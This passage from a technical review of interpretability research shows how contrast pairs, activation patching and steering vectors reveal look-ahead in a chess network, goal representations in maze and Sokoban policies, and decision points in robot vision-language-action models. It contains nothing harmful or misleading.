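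A reader of an online summary by Jenner and colleagues suggested that the network instead recognizes patterns several moves long. For example, it may have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king stands in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file. Such a pattern includes the open path to the king, so a pawn on h6 would break it, and patching might well point to h4. The contrast pairs can't rule this out. Separate memorized patterns don't easily explain the piece heads and L12H12, because the same few components work across thousands of different positions. But a network could also use general components to recognize patterns, and the two explanations aren't sharply distinct.

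### Positions without a past

Leela's network normally receives the seven preceding positions along with the current one. If an experimenter adds a pawn only to the current board, the pawn is missing from the earlier positions, and the network may respond to that contradiction instead of to the file the pawn blocks.

Jenner and colleagues tried leaving the history blank, repeating the current position, and inventing a valid but meaningless history. In most cases the choice hardly affected the output, but in some it changed it a lot, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore trained the network further until it behaved the same with and without a history, and ran all their experiments on this version with no history. This version solved puzzles and played as well as the original. They also observed informally that some attention heads they had already interpreted seemed to do the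 same job as before.

Their solution removes the contradiction from both members of the pair, but the results apply strictly to the retrained network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* returned to the original network. Lichess puzzles come from real games, so the researchers could download each game and give the clean position its true history. They gave the edited position the same history, although no legal move leads from its last position to the edited board. They then repeated the construction of the pairs and the patching in two other ways:

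| Test | Network | History of the clean position | History of the edited position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | Original | The real game | The clean position's game |
| First check | Original | The clean position, repeated | The edited position, repeated |
| Second check | Retrained by Jenner and colleagues | None | None |

The main experiment and both checks gave the same qualitative results. This agreement is good evidence because each has a different fault. The main experiment has a contradiction in only one member of the pair, the first check gives both members a history in which nobody moves, and the second uses a different network. However, the results agree on averages over thousands of puzzles, and a single pair could still be misleading because the history sometimes changed the output sharply.

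An experimenter could sometimes avoid the problem by adding the pawn to all eight positions, just as one would move a Pong ball in all four frames. This works only if the seven moves connecting the positions remain legal with the extra pawn on the board. Moving a piece is harder because the piece may have taken part in those moves. Jenner and colleagues judged edited histories much harder to generate than edited boards.

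### What the filters left behind

In 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, so the opponent captures the piece that just moved. After Jenner and colleagues filtered for puzzles that the weak network could not solve, the share was 83%. Many of these puzzles are sacrifices, which a weak network probably rejects because they lose a piece at once, so the filter mostly selected sacrifices.

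This matters because the effects were generally much weaker in the other puzzles, so the average of 1.88 depends on the mix of puzzles. Suppose the effect of patching the third move's target were 2.1 in puzzles where the first two moves share a square and 0.8 in the rest. The average would be 1.88 if shared-square puzzles made up 83% of the set, but only 1.41 if they made up the original 47%.

Most results were weaker in the rest of the puzzles but followed the same pattern. The exception was L12H12, where removing the single weight from the third move's target to the first move's target had less effect in these puzzles than removing the other 4,095, the reverse of the overall result. The head may do something else in those positions. The claim that it carries information back from a future move therefore holds mainly for puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that moved first.

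Building the pairs removes more puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the procedure found an acceptable edit for 20,670 of 23,601 solved puzzles. The researchers then excluded puzzles where the squares under comparison coincide, for example because the edit changed the third move's target itself, since an effect there would prove nothing. That left 12,080, about half of the solved puzzles. The exclusion is necessary, but it also introduces selection by removing every puzzle whose best edit falls directly on the line of play.

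Jenner and colleagues chose their filter thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the patching results. The selected puzzles still aren't necessarily typical of chess, and the researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* separates the puzzles that the earlier averages had mixed. It labels each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, numbering each new square in order. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on another, while in a 123 puzzle all three land on different squares.

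In the 112 group of puzzles, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by an average of 0.73, the largest effect of any head. It mattered less in the other groups. No single head had a strong effect in the 122 and 123 groups, and two layer 11 heads mattered more in the 111 group. Even within the 112 group, L12H12's link from the third move to the first mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. In longer lines, L12H17 was more active when there was no checkmate.

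The study also looked further ahead, to the player's moves on the fifth and seventh turns. The effect of the fifth move's target depended on what happened just before it:

| Moves three to five | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
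| The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the third move: the effect is strongest in the 112 group, then 123, then 122. The study concludes that the network processes moves at different distances by similar means. The repeated order is better evidence for a general mechanism than the size of any one effect, although not every group fits. In the 12334 group, for example, L12H12 carries information from the third move, whereas the rule predicts the fifth.

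The evidence for look-ahead is weak at the seventh move. Patching its target square had a small effect, and a probe found the square only slightly more often than it did in a random network. Collecting 2,200 puzzles of this length also required looser filters. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the filters no longer considered how obvious the opponent's reply was. Some of these puzzles may therefore need less look-ahead than the shorter ones.

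### Two good moves at once

Following one line counts as look-ahead, but search, as Jenner and colleagues use the word, also involves comparing several lines. Their experiments did not test for this comparison. A network could instead examine one promising line and fall back on a safe move if it fails.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* tested for alternative lines with puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The second and third moves of each line had to have a probability of at least 70%. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could be a quick checkmate. The edit also had to pass the filters for both lines, so one change to the board had to spoil both without the weaker network responding to it. Of about 4.06 million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

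Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. For example, if Leela is choosing between a knight move and a bishop move, damaging the information about the bishop's next move makes the knight move more likely. Leela's choice therefore depends on later moves in both lines.

This is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. If two moves share most of the total, lowering one will raise the other even if the network evaluates each line separately. L12H12 did seem to handle the lines separately, carrying information from each third move to the first move of its own line. The samples were also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four groups in the detailed results.

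The database had no puzzles with two different first moves that both force checkmate on the third move, so the study used positions built by hand. Leela sometimes chose neither checkmate, even in simple positions. In the hand-built positions, L12H12 did connect the third move of one line with the first move of the other. But these positions may be so unlike Leela's training games that this is weak evidence about its normal play.

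### When the right move loses in the last layer

Leela solves every puzzle used in the 2024 experiments, so the signs of look-ahead always appeared together with the right answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows that one can occur without the other. The paper reads out the move the network would choose after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which it calls forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one, the probability of a winning rook sacrifice reached 88% at layer 10 but ended at 12%, behind two safer rook moves.

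They built contrast pairs for these puzzles too, but had to change a filter. The correct move already has a low probability in a forgotten puzzle, so a probability below 10% would be weak evidence that the edit had an effect. They instead required the edit to lower the move's log odds by at least 1. They also required it to make the position worse for the player, whereas Jenner and colleagues had only ruled out large improvements.

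Look-ahead was intact in the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same sequence of important squares as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles used for patching, the effect of the third move's target exceeded 95% of the effects measured for random squares. A probe identified that target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The researchers also tested whether the intermediate solution depended on this information. They took 2,068 puzzles that showed look-ahead by that standard and in which the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. They then removed weights from L12H12 and from L13H3, a head that partly duplicates its function:

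| Weights removed | Puzzles in which the correct move lost first place |
|---|---|
| Third move's target to first move's target, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Third move's target to first move's target, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The rise from 29.9% to 44.4% is expected if the components are joined by an OR gate. The information may also travel by other routes, so both figures are lower bounds on how often the solution needs look-ahead.

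A learned preference for safe play seems to override the solution. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, and later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers shifted the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to those threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than expected from random shifts of the same size. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same shift but failed 129 that it had solved without it.

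The shift also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that general set that the network had not solved at any layer. It therefore does more than undo an override, and part of the recovery may come from making the network favor bold moves in puzzles where they usually work. The location of the override is clearer. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last round of attention, so only the final layer's feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, could have overridden it.

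The contrast pairs did not reveal that location because they measure what lowers the odds of the correct move, whereas Leela chooses a different move in a forgotten puzzle. To locate the override by patching, an experimenter would need a second position that has the same winning sacrifice but in which the final layer does not override it.

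## Maze and Sokoban policies: moving the goal

A maze is easier to edit than a chess position because an experimenter can move the goal without moving any walls. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues used such edits in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) to find where a policy network represents its goal.

### Cheese in one corner

The network steers a mouse that starts in the bottom left corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right 5-by-5 block of squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy still acts competently but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

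Such mazes never occurred in training, but they are suitable inputs here because the question is how the network behaves in them.

The mouse has to choose between the cheese and the top right corner only if the paths to them separate at some point, called the decision square. In about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the path distance from the decision square to the cheese. The shorter these distances were, the more likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. Moving the cheese also changes these distances, which seem to affect the choice.

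### The same goal in a different maze

About halfway through its 15 convolutional layers, the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues drew the same maze with the cheese in different places and inspected the channels by eye. They found 11 channels whose activations tracked the cheese's position.

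These pairs show that the 11 channels respond to the cheese's position. But both mazes in a pair have the same walls, so the pairs can't show whether the channels also carry information about walls. The pairs also can't show whether the rest of the network uses the channels.

The researchers therefore replaced the activations of all 11 channels with activations from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

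The 40% would be hard to interpret without the same-cheese condition. The second maze has different walls, so the new activations may carry the wrong information about walls. They may also fit badly with the 117 channels that the researchers left alone. Either problem could change the mouse's action even if the 11 channels had nothing to do with cheese. The same-cheese condition has both problems but keeps the cheese in place, so the extra 29 percentage points are good evidence that the cheese's position matters.

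The remaining 11% could come from other information in the channels or from the mismatch, and the experiment can't separate the two. The 40% figure also doesn't mean that the replacement failed in the other 60% of mazes, because the new cheese position may lie in the same direction as the old one or somewhere the mouse would ignore real cheese.

A second control tested the choice of channels. The researchers repeated the replacement with 11 randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

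| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered only for the channels that track it. However, replacing those channels had 70% as much effect when the cheese stayed in the same place as when it moved, so by this measure they are far from pure cheese detectors. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they expected. The average also includes long corridors, where the mouse has only one sensible move, so it may understate the effect at forks.

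### Moving the goal with one number

The researchers could also redirect the mouse without a second maze. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked across a maze, they removed the cheese, chose a target square and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

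Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path to the target, and each p is the probability that the mouse takes the correct step. P is a typical probability per step, so it can be compared across paths of different lengths. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These values are modest, since if every step had the same probability, the mouse would follow a 10-step path without error 1.3% of the time at 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695.

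Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they did not find. That is plausible, but the edits also imitate cheese crudely, since they raise only one value per channel and real cheese may produce a more complex pattern. A fairer test would run the network on the same maze with cheese on the target and copy the 11 channels' complete activations from that run. If real cheese still worked better, the difference would have to come from outside those channels.

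The edit was also less reliable for targets far from the path to the top right corner. The policy may cause this limit, rather than the edit, since the mouse often ignores real cheese in such places. Channel 55 may only supply a location, which later layers weigh against the policy's tendency to head for the corner. The experiment doesn't show whether the channel represents where the cheese is or where the mouse should go, because changing either would redirect the mouse.

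### Subtracting cheese and adding it

Mini and colleagues also steered the network with a vector from a contrast pair, as in the experiments on typographic attacks. They placed the mouse at its starting square, ran the network on the maze with and without cheese, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

They then added a multiple α of this "cheese vector" to the activations h at every later position of the mouse:

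h′ = h + αv

At the starting square, subtracting v (α = −1) is bound to work, because it turns the activations for the maze with cheese into those for the maze without it. Once the mouse moves, the activations change but v stays the same, so only later squares test the method. Across 100 mazes, subtracting v made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Often it moved just as it would in a maze with no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to represent cheese in a particular place rather than a general interest in cheese.

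Adding v (α = +1) did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. Turner, who proposed the cheese vector, could not explain this. One possible reason is that adding v to a maze that already contains cheese gives twice the cheese activations minus the no-cheese activations, and perhaps no maze produces that combination. Subtracting v at the starting square, by contrast, gives activations that a real maze produces. The true opposite of subtracting v would be to add it to the maze without cheese, which at the starting square would exactly reproduce the effect of real cheese.

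According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, adding a vector works when the concept lies on a straight line in the network's representations. If the maze network represents only whether cheese is present at a location, moving farther along the line may not correspond to more cheese.

### Two changes in one vector

The team also made a "top-right vector" by altering the walls so that the mouse could reach a square closer to the top right corner, then comparing this maze with the original. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner.

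The formula printed in the paper describes a different comparison:

v = h(original maze, with cheese) − h(altered maze, without cheese)

The two inputs differ in both the cheese and the walls. Adding and subtracting h(original maze, without cheese) separates the two changes:

v = [h(original, with cheese) − h(original, without cheese)] − [h(altered, without cheese) − h(original, without cheese)]

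The first bracket is the cheese vector, and the second is the effect of opening the path. Adding v would therefore strengthen the signal for cheese and weaken the signal for the open path. If the mouse's behaviour changed, we couldn't tell which of the two effects caused it.

The formula is probably a misprint. The paper's appendix subtracts the original maze from the altered one, and Turner describes the same subtraction and specifies that "the cheese is not modified". That version also fits the result, since it adds the signal for the open path. The two mazes still differ in several ways, because opening the path removes some walls, adds a route and moves the farthest square the mouse can reach.

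Subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect, an asymmetry also seen with the cheese vector. The top-right vector often worked in other mazes, but one from a small maze drew the mouse toward the middle of a larger maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, surrounded by solid wall, so the vector probably encodes a position in the picture rather than the idea of a corner. When Turner added it at 20 times its normal strength, the mouse's choices stopped making sense. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both at normal strength, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

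The single-activation results concern one network, but the cheese-vector result holds in others. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks, each with the cheese confined to a corner block of a different size. Turner found that subtracting the cheese vector worked in every network that ever took a detour to reach the cheese, although one case was ambiguous.

### Later maze agents

Later maze studies have trained new networks instead of reusing this one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the mouse's maze to test training methods that make misgeneralization less likely. Its agents receive a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture, so moving the cheese should change very few of them.

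In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. In agents trained on two goals in succession, features of the first goal remained attractive after training on the second.

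These experiments measure behaviour, so they don't locate the preferences inside the network. But the mazes would provide good contrast pairs. An experimenter could change the colour of one object, keep its shape and position, and patch between the two runs. Moving the cheese can't separate features this way, because it changes every distance to the goal.

### Redrawing a Sokoban level

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The networks in these studies use a design called DRC. It has three layers, which run three times before each move, and each layer has 32 channels with one activation per square. Unlike the maze network, it keeps activations from one move to the next, so it can store a plan.

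In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read this plan. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the player will next enter it, and another predicts the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either probe can also predict that this will never happen. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows from boxes to targets.

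The researchers then redrew levels by hand and watched how the map changed:

- With the player missing, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels these later disappeared.
- With five or six boxes and as many targets, it formed routes for the additional boxes too.
- When a new wall blocked a planned route partway through a game, the network found another route in all five examples shown.
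- When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, it switched to that route in three of five examples.

These edits show how the plan depends on the level. For instance, routes can form without a player, so the network doesn't need the player's position to plan where the boxes should go. But probes alone can't show that the network uses the plan. Even if it does, the plan might not determine its move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* showed for chess.

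Adding or removing a wall mid-level, which never happens in normal Sokoban, leaves the network with a plan for the old level, much as an Atari agent's older frames still show a moved enemy in its previous place. That mismatch is useful for testing whether the network revises its plan, but for a contrast pair it would be better to run both levels from the start.

Bush and colleagues tested another set of edited levels without using probes. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. They made versions with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares and let the network run for up to five extra steps before moving. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra steps, respectively. This is expected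 if a plan grows backward from the end of the corridor and takes time to reach the entrance. But longer corridors also require longer solutions, and the experiment doesn't show which activations carry the plan.

### Writing a plan into the network

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan controls the player by changing the network's activations while keeping the level fixed. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. If the network uses these signals, the player should take the long route and still solve the level.

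This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the player's route, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for a box's route. Random vectors of similar length worked in 28% to 34% of cases for the player and 4% to 32% for a box. The results for random vectors varied greatly, so a single random vector would have been a poor control.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard levels, where most alternative moves are bad. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's score to a chosen value α:

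h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for the desired direction, and h·p is the current score for that direction. If α is 30, the edit raises a score of 12 by 18 and leaves a score above 30 unchanged. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan in the same network without probes. Many individual channels stand for one direction. A high activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The researchers edited these channels directly:

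| Edit | Levels | Success for boxes | Success for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe vectors along two routes | Designed by hand | 56–81% | 90–99% |
| Probe vectors on one square | Standard, hard | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Direction channels | Standard | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The first row counts levels that the player solved by the long route. The other two count moments at which the edit could produce at least one alternative move, which is a generous standard. When the 2024 study averaged over the alternative directions, success fell to 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the player.

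The low scores for the player are consistent with the high ones in the first row. In the hand-designed levels, both routes lead to a solution, and the researchers edited several squares over several steps. The 2024 study edited only the current square, so the rest of the network still held the old plan. It also found that the network often returned to a better plan when the editing stopped. The 2025 study adds that the player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and its test included moments when the player was pushing one.

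The 2025 study argues that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The improvement for the player supports this, but the improvement for boxes is too small to add much, given a margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. Channels that hold only the next action scored highest, at about 99%, but this is weak evidence about planning because channels so close to the output may only relay the decision.

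Erasing the direction channels' memory gives better evidence that they store the plan. At each step, the researchers set the channels' previous activations to zero and let the network recompute them from the current level. Doing this to all 59 channels that carry routes reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger effect was not just due to erasing more channels.

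All of these edits impose values that the researchers chose. A contrast pair could instead supply values from an unedited run. An experimenter could add a wall that blocks the short route, run the network on the blocked level from the start, and copy the activations of the direction channels into the run with both routes open. If the player then took the long route, the cause would be a plan that the network itself had computed.

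### Editing the level and the network together

The most informative experiments in the 2025 study combine a redrawn level with a change inside the network. In one level, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The two routes are equally good, so both appear in the direction channels at first. Within two steps, the route with slightly stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active, which showed that these connections normally break the tie.

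In a second level, the planned route grows backward from the target, takes the wrong branch at a fork and runs into a wall. The activation on the wall square then turns strongly negative, and this negative signal spreads back along the route until the plan switches to the other branch. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the plan continued through the wall and the network did not find the correct route.

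Because the wall remained in the network's input, the experiment shows that it affects the plan through this activation. Removing the wall from the level would have shown only that it affects the plan somehow. The experiment used a single 20-by-20 level, much larger than the 10-by-10 levels used in training. But the researchers also found direction channels, connections that extend routes, and suppression between competing routes in four other networks trained separately.

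The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues differ on whether the network searches, in the sense of comparing several plans. In the 2024 study, they found no activations that represented the value of a plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this way. In the 2025 study, they found that routes compete, but they found no explicit comparison of the routes' lengths. A shorter route usually wins because it connects the box to the target first.

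## Robots and vehicles: continuous actions and linked sensors

A maze policy chooses among a few moves, so an experimenter can count how often an edit changes its choice. A policy for a robot arm or a car outputs numbers that can change by any amount, such as a steering angle or the distance a hand should travel. Nearly every edit changes these numbers slightly, and no separate label shows when the decision has changed, so the experimenter has to choose how to measure the change and how large it must be to count as a different decision.

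### Measuring a change in movement

The effect formula used for language models also works for movements. Let a be the action in the clean run, a′ the action in the contrast run and p the action after patching:

effect = (p − a′)·(a − a′) / ‖a − a′‖²

The scale is the same as before, but measured along the line between the clean and contrast actions. Suppose the hand aims 5 cm further right in the contrast run, and a patch brings it back 3 cm but also pushes it 4 cm forward. The effect is 0.6, because the formula counts only movement along that line. The forward movement needs its own measurement, since a patch that sends the hand somewhere new has not restored the clean decision.

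The threshold should be larger than the policy's ordinary variation. Many robot policies generate movements from random noise, so the same input gives slightly different movements each time. Starting both runs from the same noise removes this variation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* used the same noise for both runs in its tests on a real arm but not in simulation.

That study copied activations from a run of task A into a run of task B and measured which task the resulting movement resembled. At each step it calculated

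D = cos(p, a_A) − cos(p, a_B)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two action vectors. A step counted as an override if D was above 0.05, and as a tie if D was between −0.05 and 0.05. In π0.5, a widely used robot policy, only 0.3% of steps were ties, and task A won 99.6% of the rest. In another policy, X-VLA, task A won 99.8%, but 60% of the steps were ties, so that figure describes less than half of the run. For a third, GR00T N1.5, the override rate was 57.0% by the direction of the action and 6.7% by the velocity of the hand. A single override rate therefore means little without its measure and its share of ties.

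*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an object from the camera images and compares the resulting change in the planned path with the change after blanking the cameras. This gives each model its own scale and makes models easier to compare, although a model's response to blank images may itself be odd.

### Moving a cup by 5 cm

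Suppose a robot is about to pick up a cup, and the contrast input has the cup 5 cm to the left. A fixed camera watches from 1 metre away, and a camera on the robot's wrist is 25 cm from the cup. If both have a focal length of 600 pixels, the cup shifts by 600 × 5/100 = 30 pixels in the first picture and by 600 × 5/25 = 120 pixels in the second. These are the readings to check:

| Reading | What has to change |
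|---|---|
| Fixed camera | The cup, its shadow and reflections, the table it uncovers and anything it now hides |
| Wrist camera | The same things, from another angle and by a larger distance |
| Depth sensor, if any | The distances at the old and new positions |
| Touch and force sensors | Any contact with the cup |
| Joint readings | Nothing if the arm has not moved; the whole posture if the hand is holding the cup |
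| Earlier frames and readings | The cup's position throughout, and the arm's response to it |
| Past and queued actions | Any movement planned for the old position |
| Instruction | Only wording that depends on position, such as "the cup beside the plate" |

A simulator can redraw both pictures, but it is harder to keep the last few readings consistent once the robot has started to move. If the cup is in its new place from the start, the history is consistent, but the arm will have taken a different path, so the two inputs also differ in posture. If the cup moves partway through the reach, the posture stays the same, but the cup appears to jump. The pair can be both minimal and consistent only before the first movement.

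### Patching between two instructions

Changing only the instruction avoids this problem. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, did this with two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Vision-language-action models take camera images, an instruction and readings of the robot's posture, and output movements. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a vision-language model processes the images and instruction, and a second network, the action expert, produces the movements.

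The clean inputs were 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated household tasks. For each contrast input, the researchers kept the images and posture and changed the instruction in one of five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym;
- replacing a word with a broader one, such as "apple" with "fruit";
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right";
- naming an object that appears in none of the scenes;
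- deleting the whole instruction.

They then copied clean activations into the contrast run, one layer of the action expert at a time, just after the layer's attention step. The measure was the loss used in training. The model starts with noise x₀ and predicts the velocity v that leads to the demonstrated actions x₁:

loss = ‖v − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

effect = loss(patched) − loss(contrast)

The effect is negative when a patch brings the prediction closer to the demonstration. Because patching every layer is slow, the researchers first estimated the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the clean and contrast activations by the gradient of the loss. They then checked selected layers by patching them directly.

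Reversing a direction had the largest estimated effects in both models, especially in layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T. In GR00T, the instruction mattered mainly in about the first ten layers, in an alternating pattern that matches the layers where information from the vision-language model enters. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the first layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym.

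The location is more certain for GR00T than for π0.5. The correlation between the estimates and the real patching results was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. When the researchers reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates for layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while real patching gave effects between −0.05 and −0.35. Real patching still supported the importance of π0.5's early layers. The paper attributes negative effects in the last layers to corruption that happens to help, but by its own formula such corruption would give a positive effect, so the signs need careful interpretation.

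The measure also can't show whether a model followed a changed instruction or was confused by it. If the instruction changes from "left plate" to "right plate" and the model correctly reaches right, its loss rises because the demonstration still goes left. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore conclude that language influences the movement, not that the models interpret it correctly. Demonstrations of the new task would be a fairer target.

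### Moving, swapping and removing objects

Other researchers have instead changed the scene and recorded whether the robot completes its task. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which robot policies often succeed more than 90% of the time. When they changed the objects' positions, the policies OpenVLA and π0 failed every time, and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time on any group of tasks. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the robot still closed its hand where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of soup there, the robot picked up the soup.

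Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies replay memorized movements. The empty grasp supports this, although a policy with no way to refuse has to do something when its target is missing. Moving the target is a better test because a correct movement still exists.

The main position test is not minimal, however. According to *RageVLA* (2026), it swaps the positions of two to four objects, so another object may end up where the target was. A robot hand that goes there could be following a memorized location or mistaking one object for the other. A second test moves only the target, by graded distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed beyond 0.2 units and π0.5 beyond 0.4, but *RageVLA* notes that nobody defined the units.

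Some newer policies still have difficulty when objects swap positions. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports no successes on five tasks after two objects were swapped. But in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a new policy succeeded 57.5% of the time with swapped positions, compared with 20.8% for π0.5. When the scene stayed the same but the task changed, the new policy succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 0.75% for π0.5. Policies trained on these tasks therefore do not inevitably memorize movements.

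*Not All Features Are Created Equal* recorded π0.5's activations as a real arm picked up an object, then moved the object 10 to 15 cm and replayed the activations. The arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts. Without the replayed activations, it went to the object. The study takes this as evidence that the action expert stores movements as fixed coordinates.

The patch makes this result hard to avoid because it overwrites the last two of the expert's 18 layers at all 50 action positions, and the network computes its movement from those activations. Even a policy that had located the object properly would repeat its old movement if its final activations were replaced with old ones. The result therefore shows where the finished motor command is, but not which step chose the destination. Patching earlier layers between two runs that differ only in the object's position would be more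 informative.

### One step or a whole run

A small difference in one action can grow. If an edit turns a car by 1° at 10 metres per second, the car drifts sideways by about 17 cm each second, or almost 0.9 metres in five seconds. The policy can also correct the drift if it detects the lane markings. A large difference in one step may not matter, as when a robot arm takes a higher path to the same cup.

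The two kinds of test can therefore disagree about the same policy, because the wording of an instruction can affect a movement without determining where it ends. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the wording changes π0.5's predicted movement. But in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, π0.5 completed a task in 96.7% of 30 runs after being told not to do it. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) likewise found that policies carried out the original task after the instruction named a different object in the same scene.

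In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built contrast pairs from whole runs. The two runs in each of their 8,000 pairs start from the same state with the same random seed. The second run repeats the first run's actions exactly until the hand comes near a chosen object. Then the researchers change one thing, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle. They checked beforehand that moved objects had support, stayed within reach and in view, and did not collide with anything.

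Success rates fell for all 14 policies after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Changes to the position of the target or its destination lowered success rates by 21.2 to 52.4 points, and camera shifts and sensor noise lowered them by 13.3 to 49.7. Comparing the pairs also shows individual gains and losses that averages combine. MolmoAct2 solved 6,427 cases without a change and failed 1,336 of these with one, but it also solved 264 cases only with the change. Its overall success rate fell by 13.4 points, while it lost 20.8% of the cases it had solved.

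These losses don't show where in the network a decision is made. Many policies plan several actions at once, so the robot may finish a queue of old movements before the network receives a picture of the new scene. More frequent pictures did not remove the losses, so the queue doesn't fully explain them. The best time to patch is when the network first receives the changed scene, while the robot's posture is still the same in both runs.

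### The brake light and the pedestrian

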